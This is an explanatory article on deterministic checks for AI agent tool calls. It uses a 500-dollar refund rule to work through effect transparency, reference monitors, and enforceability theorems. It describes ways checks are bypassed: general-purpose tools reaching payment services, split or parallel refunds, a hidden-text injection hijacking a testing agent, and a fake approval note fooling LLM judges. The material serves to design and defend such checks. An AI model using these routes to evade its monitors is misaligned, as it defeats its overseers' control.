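# Effect-transparent tools for AI agents: how sandboxing, nested checks, narrow tools and limits by autonomy level keep deterministic checks valid

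## What is an effect-transparent tool, and why do checks on AI agents depend on it?

An effect-transparent tool makes clear from an AI agent's call, before it runs, at least the effects that are relevant to a given policy. This matters because many systems apply a fixed rule to an agent's request before executing it, and the rule can be only as reliable as the information in the request.

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines it in nearly the same way and adds that running the model does nothing to the world by itself. The model produces text, and money moves or emails go out only when other software treats part of that text as a request and carries it out. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* names four parts of an agent: the model, the harness around it, the tools (such as an email account or an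 expense system) and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach. The harness is ordinary software that receives the model's requests, runs them and returns the results, so its owners can build a check into it that doesn't involve a language model.

### One tool call, from proposal to execution

Take an online shop whose support agent can issue refunds. A customer writes that a blender arrived cracked. The model looks up the order and then produces a tool call, which is a tool's name with its arguments:

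`refund(order_id="A-1043", amount=120)`

No money has moved yet. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (2026), an Internet-Draft on this step, uses the term "Candidate Act" for a call in this state. The harness turns the text into a name and arguments, and can then let the call through, refuse it, rewrite it or hold it for a person. If the call goes through, the harness contacts the payment service and adds the reply to the model's context, and the loop repeats. A refusal is also added to the context, and the model can try something else.

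Programmers call the stopping point a hook. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes hooks that the harness owns and the model cannot skip. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, builds an authorization system on one, `before_tool_call`, and lists its counterparts in existing products: `PreToolUse` in Claude Code, `on_tool_start` in LangChain, `beforeShellExecution` in Cursor. In all of them the tool waits for the hook's answer. Uchibeke writes the decision as a function:

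authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call. P is the agent's "passport", a signed record of its identity, capabilities and limits. Π is a policy pack, a list of rules for one kind of action. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and a signed log entry L. It denies the call if the passport is inactive or does not list the capability, if no policy pack covers it, or if the agent's owner has not passed enough identity checks. Otherwise, it goes through the rules one by one and denies the call at the first match. The refund pack, for example, requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and it denies any amount above the agent's limit per transaction.

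Uchibeke wants the function to have five properties. It always gives the same decision for the same inputs, it gives a decision for every valid input, it denies the call if the policy is missing or the passport is bad, it leaves a signed record of every decision, and no call runs without an "allow". Uchibeke concedes that this last property depends on the framework invoking the hook. It is one part of what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that no effect can bypass the check.

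A public contest suggests why instructing a model to respect a limit may not be enough, though the evidence deserves some caution because Uchibeke's company, APort, sells this kind of check. People tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. Under a permissive policy 588 of 788 attempts succeeded, and under the strictest policy none of 879 did. Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as granting no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so that result shows that the hook enforced the policy. The contest hardly tested how well a rule can separate good transfers from bad ones. The 588 is the more useful number, since it gives some idea of what happens when the model's own judgement is the main defence.

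### The 500-dollar rule

Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, published a rule for this kind of agent in Cedar, a language for authorization policies. The rule sits in a gateway that all the agent's tool calls must pass through. It lets a user tagged as the refund agent call the refund tool when `context.input.amount < 500`.

Read literally, the rule limits each call. Two refunds of 499 dollars on the same order both pass, and the customer collects 998. Elsewhere in the post Brooker describes a stricter policy in words, with one refund per order and never more than the purchase price. The example from here on lies between the two: the agent may refund at most 500 dollars per order, in total. That takes one more ingredient, a record of earlier refunds that the agent cannot edit:

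already_refunded(order_id) + amount ≤ 500

The check allows a refund of 120 dollars on a new order but blocks a second refund of 400 dollars on the same order, because that would bring the total to 520. Uchibeke's rules could not express this because they don't use outside state, though a planned version adds running totals. Other designs do use outside state. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines its check as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) also includes "trusted external state" among the inputs, and calls a check deterministic when the same call, policies, schema and trusted state always yield the same plan.

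Now give the same agent a second tool, `run_python(code)`, which runs whatever program the model writes. Suppose the program has network access and the shop's payment credential, as it might if someone installed the tool to let the agent analyse sales figures. The model proposes:

`run_python(code="import job; job.run()")`

This call contains no amount, so the rule has nothing to compare with 500. The file `job.py` may format a table or send 5,000 dollars to a stranger, and the check receives the same string either way. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) state in *Cordon* that any mechanism observes only a projection of what the agent does. If a forbidden run and a legitimate run have the same projection, the mechanism cannot reliably tell which to stop. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) makes the same point with the shell command `bash payload.sh`, which gives a check only the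 path of a script.

Giving the check the whole source code helps, but a program can fetch the amount from a web page while it runs, so the amount isn't available at the time of the check. The check must then either refuse or allow every such call. Uchibeke's engine denies any call that lacks a required field, so it would refuse them all, which is safe but makes the tool useless.

### The definition

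For a given call, let E be the set of its actual effects that are relevant to the policy. Let B be the set of effects that a program computes from the call and trusted state before the call runs. The tool is effect-transparent for that policy if two conditions hold for every call the agent can make.

- Containment: B always contains E.
- Tightness: whenever the policy would permit E, it also permits B.

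Assume the policy is a set of prohibitions and caps, so removing an effect never turns a permitted set into a forbidden one. Containment then makes approval safe, because a policy that permits the predicted effects B must also permit the actual effects E, which B contains. If the prediction is also tight, the check never refuses a call whose actual effects the policy permits, so checking B always gives the same verdict as checking E.

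Either condition is trivial to meet alone. If B includes every possible effect, containment holds for any tool, but the policy has to refuse every call. If B is empty, tightness holds, but the policy permits every call. In practice, B can be a little too broad, which causes some needless refusals, but containment must hold if anyone is to rely on the check.

Here is how the 500-dollar rule fares with four tools.

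| Tool | What a check can work out beforehand | Transparent for the 500-dollar rule? |
|---|---|---|
| `refund(order_id, amount)` | This amount on this order, plus earlier refunds from the ledger | Yes, if the tool pays exactly once |
| `refund_order(order_id)`, which refunds the full price | The price and earlier refunds, both from the ledger | Yes, although the call contains no amount |
| `run_python(code)` with network access and the payment credential | Possibly any refund on any order | No, the bound is far too loose |
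| `run_python(code)` in a container with neither | Changes to files in the container, and no refunds | Yes, as long as the container holds |

The condition in the first row matters. If the payment service times out and the tool resends the request without reporting it, the customer may receive 240 dollars instead of the 120 the check computed. In that case, containment fails because of the tool's code, and nothing in the call's arguments reveals the problem.

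The table also shows that a tool's transparency depends on how it is deployed and which policy is being checked. If the container in the last row held customers' photographs of damaged goods, the tool would still be transparent for the rule about refunds, but it would be opaque for a rule against deleting customers' photographs, since the program could delete any of them. The refund tool could also be opaque for some rules. Suppose the shop also has a rule that customer data must not leave the company, and the refund tool sends each customer's name to an outside fraud-screening firm. The call `refund("A-1043", 120)` doesn't show that the name is sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an assistant can process records locally or through a hosted service, and only using the hosted service discloses the records to a third party.

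Deterministic checks cannot enforce some rules even when a tool call shows its whole effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient. The call `send_email(to, body)` shows the recipient and the full text, but deciding whether the text contains personal information requires interpreting it, which Ray leaves to a fallible judge. Redesigning the tool would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the rule.

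### General-purpose and narrow tools

A general-purpose tool, such as a shell, code interpreter or browser, takes a program or open-ended instructions as its argument. A narrow tool, such as `refund`, performs one kind of operation and takes typed, limited arguments. Narrow tools tend to be transparent and general-purpose tools tend not to be, but there are exceptions. The refund tool with the fraud check is narrow but opaque, and the interpreter in the empty container is general-purpose but transparent for refunds.

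One general-purpose tool can let an agent bypass the limits built into all its other tools. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined a single coding-agent session with 43 tools visible at the start, and sorted what they could do into ten classes of effect. The shell alone reached five of the ten, so removing every other tool that declared one of those five effects would still have left that effect available. The agent did the sorting from the tools' own descriptions, and the paper calls the result "a reading, not an audit", so the exact count deserves little weight, but the problem hardly depends on it. If the support agent has both `refund` and an unconfined `run_python`, the 500-dollar rule governs only the refunds that the model chooses to request through `refund`.

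People who build these checks mostly state this as an assumption. Brooker says in a footnote that tools must not be open to being "deputized" into side effects of their own, a condition he thinks cloud services largely meet because their makers already expect hostile clients. Uchibeke lists unintended side effects of authorized actions among the threats the system does not defend against. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) comes closest to the definition above, since it counts a boundary as deterministic only if the path from approved action to executed side effect is also deterministic. Millstone and colleagues say that when the translation from calls into policy terms omits a field the policy needs, the system must deny the call or govern it by other means.

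### Related terms

"Effect-transparent tool" is not a settled term. Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no paper that applies it to agent tools, so its first use is unclear. The term can also be confusing because "transparent" already has a meaning in enforcement theory. Ray uses "transparent" for a gate that leaves every compliant run unchanged, which is a property of the check, not the tool.

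*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the closest established relative, the effect-typed tool. Each tool declares whether it is pure, reads, writes or is destructive, and whether repeating it changes anything. It also declares a footprint, the resources it touches, as a pattern over its arguments. A tool that updates a calendar event has the footprint `event:{event_id}`, and an argument still unknown at the time of analysis becomes a wildcard. This is a working version of B, and the idea goes back to type-and-effect systems for compilers in 1988. Whether the labels are detailed enough depends on the policy. Kovalenko and Redchych class a refund as destructive, which is enough for the rule "ask before any destructive call" but too coarse for the 500-dollar rule, because the label doesn't include an amount.

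The labels in common use are even coarser. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a server label a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools in the protocol's official registry and found that such labels were widespread but useful only as rough hints.

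Other papers address the same idea in different ways. *PACE* (2026) freezes a call's arguments and expands its "schema-defined effects" before deciding. *Contract2Tool* (2026) uses tool contracts, with preconditions and effects borrowed from classical planning, and tries to learn them from evidence about the tool. Chen and colleagues' "effect boundary" concerns the moment when a side effect becomes durable or visible outside. A run violates this boundary by committing an effect that the user's intent, the agent's authority or the policy does not allow at that moment.

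### Ways to restore transparency

When a tool is opaque for a policy that matters, its owners have several options. They can split it into narrow tools, so that each call carries the arguments a rule needs. They can verify the effects that the tool declares, which gives some evidence of containment beyond the developer's word. They can run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits E by restricting the files, network and credentials a program can reach, whatever its code does. Brooker's design uses a sandbox whose only exit is the gateway. A trial run on a restorable copy, or a queue like the one Chen and colleagues build, which holds outgoing effects until they pass a check, lets the check examine the effects themselves instead of a prediction. The harness can also check the calls inside a program. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) does this in a limited way by scanning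 agent-written code for tool invocations before it runs. Finally, the owners can withhold the tool from agents that act with too little human involvement, which they can judge using the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), based on the user's role.

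## What can a deterministic check guarantee?

A deterministic check can guarantee that an agent never breaks a rule, whatever the model proposes. The guarantee holds only if the rule is of a kind that a check can enforce and every relevant effect passes through the check. Both conditions come from work on operating systems that predates AI agents by decades.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who could write programs on the machine and use them to attack its security mechanism. An agent with a code interpreter is in much the same position. Anderson also explained that testing a system with a team of hired attackers can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the system's security is still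 unknown.

This work produced the reference monitor. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides that credits the idea to Anderson, describes it as a component that intercepts every event relevant to the policy, blocks any that would violate it, and is safe from tampering. The monitor is usually also required to be simple enough for people to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this verification "certifying" a mechanism, which means checking its accuracy, correctness and completeness.

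For the refund agent, complete mediation means that every refund has to pass through the check. The agent must also have no way to edit the check or the ledger of earlier refunds, and the rule should be short enough for somebody at the shop to read and test. An unconfined shell can break the first condition by calling the payment service directly, and the second by overwriting the ledger. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* therefore requires operating-system and network controls to enforce mediation, rather than relying on the agent's code to follow a convention. It also recommends refusing side effects when the policy engine or the audit log is down.

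### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. Such a mechanism can use only the steps so far, not future steps or other runs that might have happened, and any rejection must come after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties.

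A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. More exactly, every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, called a bad prefix. If P is the set of permitted runs, x is a run and x≤n is its first n steps, then

x ∉ P ⟹ there is an n such that, for every continuation y, x≤n · y ∉ P

The 500-dollar rule is a safety property because once the agent has refunded 600 dollars on an order, nothing it does later makes the run acceptable.

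"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because at any point the refund might still come. A monitor can stop an agent from paying too much, but it can't make the agent pay. A monitor also can't tell from a log of a 120 dollar refund whether the agent broke a rule that refund decisions must not depend on the customer's name, because that depends on what the agent would have done with a different name. Schneider gives the example of information flow, where monitors that are said to prevent it enforce a stricter rule. The shop could also enforce a stricter rule by never letting the agent read the name.

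A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, so the converse of the theorem is false. "No customer waits more than 24 hours for an answer" is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the shop replaces the 24 hours with a limit of 50 agent steps, the monitor can enforce the limit by halting the agent.

### Ray's theorem for agents

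Schneider's monitor ends the program. A check on an agent usually refuses one call and lets the agent carry on, and the calls it allows may be impossible to undo. Ray proves a version of the result for this setting. The "gate" in the theorem decides on each proposed call from the history of effects so far, the call itself and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, Π, that some trusted source supplies. Ray asks two things of it:

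- Soundness: for every sequence of proposals, the effects that actually happen contain no bad prefix.
- Transparency: if the proposed sequence complies with the policy, the gate changes nothing.

Theorem 1 then states, for any policy P that permits at least one run:

a deterministic gate can enforce P ⟺ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[𝒯; Π]

Good(P) is the set of histories that contain no bad prefix. RA[𝒯; Π] is the class of sets that can be recognised by machines with a finite number of states, some registers for data and a counter for each key (such as an order number). 𝒯 fixes which comparisons these machines may make. For gates that can run any program, the second condition instead requires that some algorithm can decide whether a history is still good.

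One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the machine alongside the agent and refuses exactly those calls that would put the machine in a bad state. The other half is by contradiction. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run whose every finite beginning also begins some permitted run. At each step the gate has the same information as it would in some permitted run, so transparency requires it to allow the call. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden run, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that the same limit holds even if the gate is randomized or can substitute one call for another.

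Ray's example of a rule outside the theorem is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A gate that allows the payment cannot take it back if the confirmation never comes, and a gate that blocks it has interfered with a run that might have complied. A mechanism that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives does enforce the rule, as long as the payment can wait. The shop might find it easier to require a confirmation before each refund instead, which is a safety property.

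### Two refunds of 300 dollars

Suppose the agent proposes `refund("A-1043", 300)` twice. As with Brooker's rule, a limit on each call lets both through, for a total of 600 dollars. Because the two calls are identical, a check that receives only the call has to allow both or refuse both, however it interprets the arguments. Allowing both makes the check unsound, while refusing both blocks a first refund that the policy permits.

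The check needs the record of earlier refunds. Let S be that record, with one running total per order, starting at zero. For a call `refund(k, v)`:

allow if S[k] + v ≤ 500, and then set S[k] to S[k] + v

| Proposed call | Limit of 500 per call | Total on the order so far | Limit of 500 per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund("A-1043", 300)` | Allow | 0 | Allow |
| `refund("A-1043", 300)` | Allow | 300 | Refuse, since the total would be 600 |
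| `refund("A-1043", 200)` | Allow | 300 | Allow |
| `refund("B-2210", 450)` | Allow | 0 | Allow |

This is one of Ray's keyed counters, like the paper's own example of a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. Basin et al. (2012) also give history-based access control as an example of a policy in Schneider's class.

The formula can fail in practice in several ways. Ray's counters only go up, so the tool has to reject negative amounts. Otherwise, a "refund" of minus 300 dollars would make room for another real one. Each order number needs a single spelling, or `A-1043` and `a-1043` get separate totals. The theorem also assumes that the gate handles one call at a time. If the harness runs both 300-dollar calls in parallel and each check reads the ledger before it records either payment, both pass. The check and the update of the total have to happen in one indivisible step.

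Running totals deal with only some of the harm that builds up over several calls. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* calls checks on single actions "necessary but not sufficient", because permitted actions can add up to a data leak or gradually weaken a system's configuration. A history of calls helps when designers can specify in advance what must not accumulate. It is easy to set a limit on dollars per order but much harder to define when a configuration is slowly becoming unsafe, and according to the paper, designers would fall back on probabilistic detectors for the harder case.

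### A guarantee that does not depend on the model

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, make the promise of a deterministic check most explicit. Their subject is agents that test other people's computer systems for weaknesses, where the same action may be legitimate against one target and a crime against another. A contract consists of the targets in scope, the allowed and forbidden effects, budgets, and a list of where findings may go. Before each effect e, the monitor checks all of these against the history τ of earlier effects e₁, e₂ and so on. The budget clause for a resource r is

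costᵣ(e) + Σⱼ costᵣ(eⱼ) ≤ B(r)

If r is "dollars refunded on order A-1043" and B(r) is 500, this is the running total again. It differs slightly from Ray's version because a contract tracks a finite list of resources. The shop would have to add each new order to that list, whereas Ray's counters start at zero for any new order.

The soundness theorem covers every finite sequence P of proposed effects. If Run_C(P) is the sequence of effects that remain after the monitor for contract C refuses the inadmissible ones, then Run_C(P) satisfies C. The proof proceeds one effect at a time. The empty history complies, a refusal leaves the history unchanged, and an allowed effect has passed the test that defines compliance. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

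This guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. In one of their examples, a testing agent may send requests only to subdomains of example.com, and a page on the site contains hidden text telling it to send its findings to evil.com. The agent obeys, but the monitor blocks the request because evil.com is out of scope. It would block the same request if the model were badly trained or malicious.

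The proof is short because the monitor applies the definition of compliance directly, which leaves the assumptions to do most of the work. The main one is the Effect Observability Assumption. Every real effect of the modelled kinds (network, file and process effects, in the paper's main example) must correspond to an event, and the monitor must receive that event before the effect happens. David and colleagues break this into three duties for whoever deploys the system:

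- The events are complete and accurate. A refund of 120 dollars has to reach the monitor as 120 dollars on the right order. The payment tool that silently resends a request and pays 240 fails here.
- Each event reaches the monitor in time, and a refused effect cannot happen anyway.
- The events declare every flow of data that the contract is supposed to govern.

Where the monitor sits also affects which rules it can enforce. A hook in the operating system's kernel can report which server a program contacts, but encryption hides the kind of web request, so the hook cannot enforce a rule that allows only reading. Encryption would also hide the amount in a request to the payment service, so a monitor for the 500-dollar rule has to sit where the amount is still readable, such as in the refund tool or a gateway in front of the payment service.

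The theorem no longer applies if even one tool can bypass the monitor. David and colleagues mention tools that load kernel modules, use hardware directly or communicate through a separate channel. The support agent's `run_python` is another example if it has the payment credential and the monitor receives only tool calls, because the refund happens inside the program. Schneider had made a similar point about a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including any that are buried deep in the system. Likewise, the shop's definition of "refund" would have to cover store credit and replacement vouchers if the shop means to limit those too.

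The theorem also does not cover anything the events do not record. The hijacked tester could encode its findings in the text of a permitted request to the site it is testing, or in the timing of its requests. David and colleagues exclude both from the guarantee. They present a formal model but no working enforcement system, so their paper offers no evidence on how often real deployments meet the three duties.

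### Why no check can judge every program

It is tempting to avoid all this by having the check read the code that the agent wants to run. Suppose someone offers a function `safe(code)` that always finishes and always answers correctly whether the code will keep to the 500-dollar rule. Take any program M and input x, and write this:

```
simulate(M, x)
refund("A-1043", 5000)
```

The first line simulates M without any outside effects. The second line runs only if the simulation ends. The code therefore breaks the rule exactly when M halts on x, so we could use `safe` to determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so `safe` cannot exist.

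David and colleagues use this construction to show that no procedure can certify in advance that an arbitrary tool will never attempt a forbidden effect. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It covers any property of what programs compute, rather than of their text, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem also applies to checking code against a longer list of suspicious commands and to having a more capable model read it, since both are algorithms.

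The result rules out only a check that is right about every program. Many programs are easy to judge, and a check can confidently approve `print(2 + 2)`.

The argument from halting doesn't apply to programs with a time limit. If the harness stops every program after 60 seconds, a check could in principle simulate those 60 seconds and observe what happens. But the check would then have to run the program rather than just read it, and it would need the same web pages, database replies and clock readings that the program will get in the real run. For an agent's code, the lack of this information is probably a bigger obstacle than Turing's theorem.

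### What remains possible

A check can give a guarantee by approving only programs it can show to be harmless, although it will then also reject many harmless ones. Schneider's results support this, because a monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the intended one also enforces the intended one. In the extreme case, the monitor allows nothing. Command filters often instead block what looks dangerous and allow everything else. The theory gives no guarantee for such filters, so how often they err has to be measured.

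The owners can instead limit what a program can do, without reading its code. A program that cannot reach the payment service, directly or through another program, cannot issue a refund, whatever its code says. The owners then need to check what the program can reach, which a sandbox is meant to control, rather than solve the harder problem of predicting what its code will do.

A monitor that observes effects at run time only has to check whether the next refund would take the order past 500 dollars. It doesn't have to predict everything the program might do, which is impossible. Schneider describes prototypes that insert such checks into the compiled code of Intel and Java programs, so that each relevant step triggers one. However, the monitor may stop a program halfway, after the first 300 dollars have gone out, and somebody then has to sort out the rest. It also has to follow the calls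 a program makes while running, which a check at the tool call alone does not.

The last option is to restrict the language. If the agent may submit only a list of refunds with the amounts written out, with no loops, conditions or downloads, the check can add up the amounts before anything runs. Schneider discusses a related idea called proof-carrying code, where whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer checks the proof before running the program, and this check is mechanical even when the proof is hard to find.

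The rule language also needs to be restricted. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can test whether each is zero, no tool can always tell whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. Such a tool is possible, though it may be slow, if the counters are separate, only go up, and are compared only with fixed numbers. The 500-dollar rule can be written in this more restricted language.

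### A deterministic decision can be wrong

Determinism makes a check predictable and lets people test it or replay its decisions, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is the one the shop meant. For example, a deterministic rule that allows any single refund under 500 dollars still allows a refund of 600 dollars on one order if it is made in two instalments.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* sets four conditions for a deterministic boundary: the path from approved action to side effect is deterministic, the same inputs lead to the same authorization decision, arguments are validated deterministically, and the audit log is complete and shows any tampering. These conditions are useful, but a system could meet all four and still enforce the wrong limit. David and colleagues acknowledge this gap by counting the contract among the things that people must trust. If the contract sets a limit of "500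 dollars per order", Lean can confirm that the monitor enforces it, but only the shop can judge whether that limit is what it wants.

A check can also give a wrong result because its inputs are wrong. Ray's theorem takes the facts in Π as given, but a language model acting as a judge may supply some of them, such as whether an email contains personal information. In that case, as *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* acknowledges, only the system's handling of the judge's answer is deterministic.

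Ray found that adding a 16-token note to the text, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, made 8 of 11 judges miss clearly more violations, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points. In a separate test, a gate with a small model as its judge cut successful attacks on an agent from 45 in 949 runs to 4. But it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's success at its tasks fell from about 25% to 18%. Across the same 389 tasks run with and without this gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it, which shows that a gate's decisions can also enable attacks that would otherwise have failed. An exact running total avoids this problem because its soundness covers every sequence of proposals, including whatever the agent tries after a refusal.

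## How often does the text of a command mislead a check?

The text of a shell command misleads checks too often for a check to rely on the text alone, although the rates vary a lot between setups. In the largest study, about 10% of the commands most at risk reached the shell or program as a different action from the one the model wrote. In a smaller study, a list of 50 forbidden patterns missed more than 85% of the dangerous actions in each of two test sets. These numbers measure different problems. The harness can alter a command after the check has approved it, and the check can misread a command that arrives unaltered.

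### Why text and effect come apart

Suppose the shop gives its support agent a shell and a small program called `issue-refund`, and the check looks for the amount in each command. This works for `issue-refund A-1043 --amount 120`, but several ordinary features of shells can defeat it:

- Some names get their meaning late. In `issue-refund A-1043 --amount "$AMOUNT"`, the shell fills in the amount after the check has finished. The shell also decides at that point which program `issue-refund` refers to, and a file path may turn out to be a link to another file.
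- Quotation marks and backslashes tell a program which characters to take literally. A command often passes through several programs with different quoting rules, and one of them may remove a mark that the next one needs.
- Defaults don't appear in the text. If `issue-refund A-1043` refunds the full price when the amount is missing, the largest refund may come from the shortest command.
- Configuration files can decide what a command does. In JavaScript projects, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test", so an agent that can edit the file can change the effect of the command without changing its text.
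- Programs start other programs. A script or build tool can launch any number of them, while the check receives only the command that started the first.

The text of a command can mislead a check even when there is no attacker. Turing's and Rice's theorems show why no check can resolve this for every possible command, so the practical question is how often the text misleads real checks.

### Commands that change after the check

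*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts five steps between a model issuing a shell command and a program acting on it: the harness packs the command into a message, a wrapper hands it to a shell, the shell parses it, the operating system passes the arguments to the program, and the program parses them again. A check on the tool call comes before most of these steps, so if a later step alters the command, the check has approved something other than what runs.

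Their main data are 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex ran for six developers at one company, in 261 Windows sessions over 11 weeks. Because rerunning old commands would have been unsafe, the researchers started each shell the way the harness does but replaced the program that would execute the command with one that only reports what it received. They compared the sent and received versions with the receiver's own parser, because different texts can mean the same thing. In a hand-labelled sample, comparing the strings directly would have flagged 15 of 35 unchanged commands as changed.

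The study focuses on 11,982 "exposed" calls, whose text has features that make a change possible. A Bash call is exposed if it has an embedded block of text, a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. A call in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, is exposed if it passes a program an argument that is empty or contains spaces, double quotes or backslashes.

| Agent and shell | Exposed calls | Changed calls | Share |
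|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, PowerShell | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex, PowerShell | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| All | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The wrapper changed some kinds of Bash command much more often. It changed 67% of those with a pair of backslashes, by merging the pair into one, and every command of at least 8,000 characters. About a third of the sessions with an exposed call (65 of 199) had at least one changed call. Of the 663 commands with backslash changes that ran before the researchers installed a repair, 535 ran the wrong action without any reported error.

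The 10% figure doesn't describe agents in general. The changed calls make up about 2.5% of all 47,828 calls. When Yang and colleagues applied the same method to Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 exposed calls changed, or about 1%. On Linux, commands that the harness passed to the shell as a single argument never changed, including in a set of 161,214 calls from outside developers. But commands can still change on Linux if the harness handles them another way. The Terminus-2 harness, for example, types commands into an interactive shell, which reacts to certain characters as if a person had typed them. Of 245 batches of keystrokes with such characters, 186 changed.

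The replay probably understates the problem for the six developers, because it used the shortest wrapper that each harness generates, and some real sessions used a longer one that cut off more commands. Among 426 calls that failed with a parse error, the researchers traced 306 to changes made to the commands after the model wrote them and 84 to mistakes in what the model wrote. In all 306 cases, the agent received an error message indicating that its own text was at fault.

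Yang and colleagues did not test a policy check, so nobody knows how often such a change turns a permitted action into a forbidden one. It is easy to construct a case, though. Suppose the agent runs this in PowerShell:

`issue-refund A-1043 --note "" --amount 120`

The version of PowerShell in the study can drop an empty argument. The program would then receive `--note --amount 120`, and a careless parser might take `--amount` as the text of the note, find no amount and refund the full price. For a 900-dollar order, the check would count a refund of 120 dollars, but the customer would receive 900. Containment, as defined, would fail even though the check read the command correctly.

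Tools with typed arguments have a milder version of the problem. The study also tested 22 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, and 10 of them changed at least one call. On Windows, when asked to write a file called `a:b`, one file server wrote to a hidden stream attached to the file `a`. The servers reported every changed call to the agent as a success, and the tools' descriptions mentioned none of the changes.

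The researchers' repair, INTACT, delivers the command in a form that the faulty step doesn't parse, such as a file, and refuses the call if no such form exists. In the company's later Claude Code sessions, it rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed. None of the rerouted calls that ran changed, and the median added delay was 4 milliseconds per call. The shell now receives the text that the check approved, provided that the check still runs on the original command, not the rerouted one. But the shell still fills in variables and looks up names afterwards.

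### What a gate recovers from an unaltered command

The gate in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* translates a command into a structured action before judging it. The action includes the operation, its arguments, its target files and whether each file is in a protected or unprotected zone. The translator marks a command as undecidable if the command contains a pipeline or another construct that the translator cannot work out in advance. The gate then allows the action, denies it or asks for review.

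In the main experiment, the author ran 65 test scripts on a Linux system with and without the gate. Twenty-five scripts had effects that the policy forbids when run without the gate, and none did with it. All 8 harmless scripts still ran with the gate. The gate could do this because it received the full text of each script, not just the command that starts it.

A stricter setting, which also blocked everything the gate flagged for human review, stopped all 8 harmless scripts without preventing any further harm. These flags all came from comment lines and from standard text that the script generator had added around the real commands. Once the author removed that text, the strict setting blocked no harmless scripts. So text with no effect can also mislead a check, here into refusing harmless scripts.

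To find out what each script did, the author built a tree of decoy files and compared snapshots taken before and after each run. In 3 of 117 runs (2.6%), the decoy tree changed in a way that the comparison could not attribute to the command. If a command creates a file and a second name for it while running, neither can appear in the earlier snapshot. The 2.6% is therefore an error in the measuring method, not the share of files that the gate missed, which the paper does not report. The paper calls the figure a "lower bound of the method" because a better gate would not reduce it. Removing this error would take another pass after the command has run, which is too late for a check that must finish before the command runs.

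The gate did less well on commands that its author had not written for it. A separate audit used 216 commands adapted from an earlier Windows test set, and the gate allowed 30 that it should have stopped according to the original labels. The author had predicted zero. In 11 of the 30, the attack was in a document or script, and the adapted test contained only a command referring to it. Another 9 came from mistakes in adapting the commands, and 10 from rules that protect files by name, which this gate does not support. The paper counts only those 10 as possible blind spots of the gate. But cases like the 11 would also arise in practice if a check received a command without the script it refers to.

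A translator can fail dangerously by giving the gate an empty set of predicted effects, which satisfies almost any policy. Two bugs from the same project did this. In one, a command with broken syntax produced an empty list of arguments, so the gate found no target and had nothing to deny. In the other, a trailing space inside quotation marks hid the target of a command that deletes a whole directory. A rule requiring review whenever the gate found no target had been catching this by accident, and when the author relaxed the rule, the gate allowed the deletion. A safer translator treats "no effects found" as a failure unless it can show that the command has none.

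The author fixed both bugs, and the gate also scored 61 out of 61 on a fixed table of test cases. This score is limited evidence because one person wrote the cases, the rules and the tests of the rules, and the author acknowledges that all three may share a blind spot. The gate also checks only what a command does to files. A command that sends a refund request over the network would have no file target, so the 500-dollar rule would need a different translator.

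### Deny-lists and allowlists

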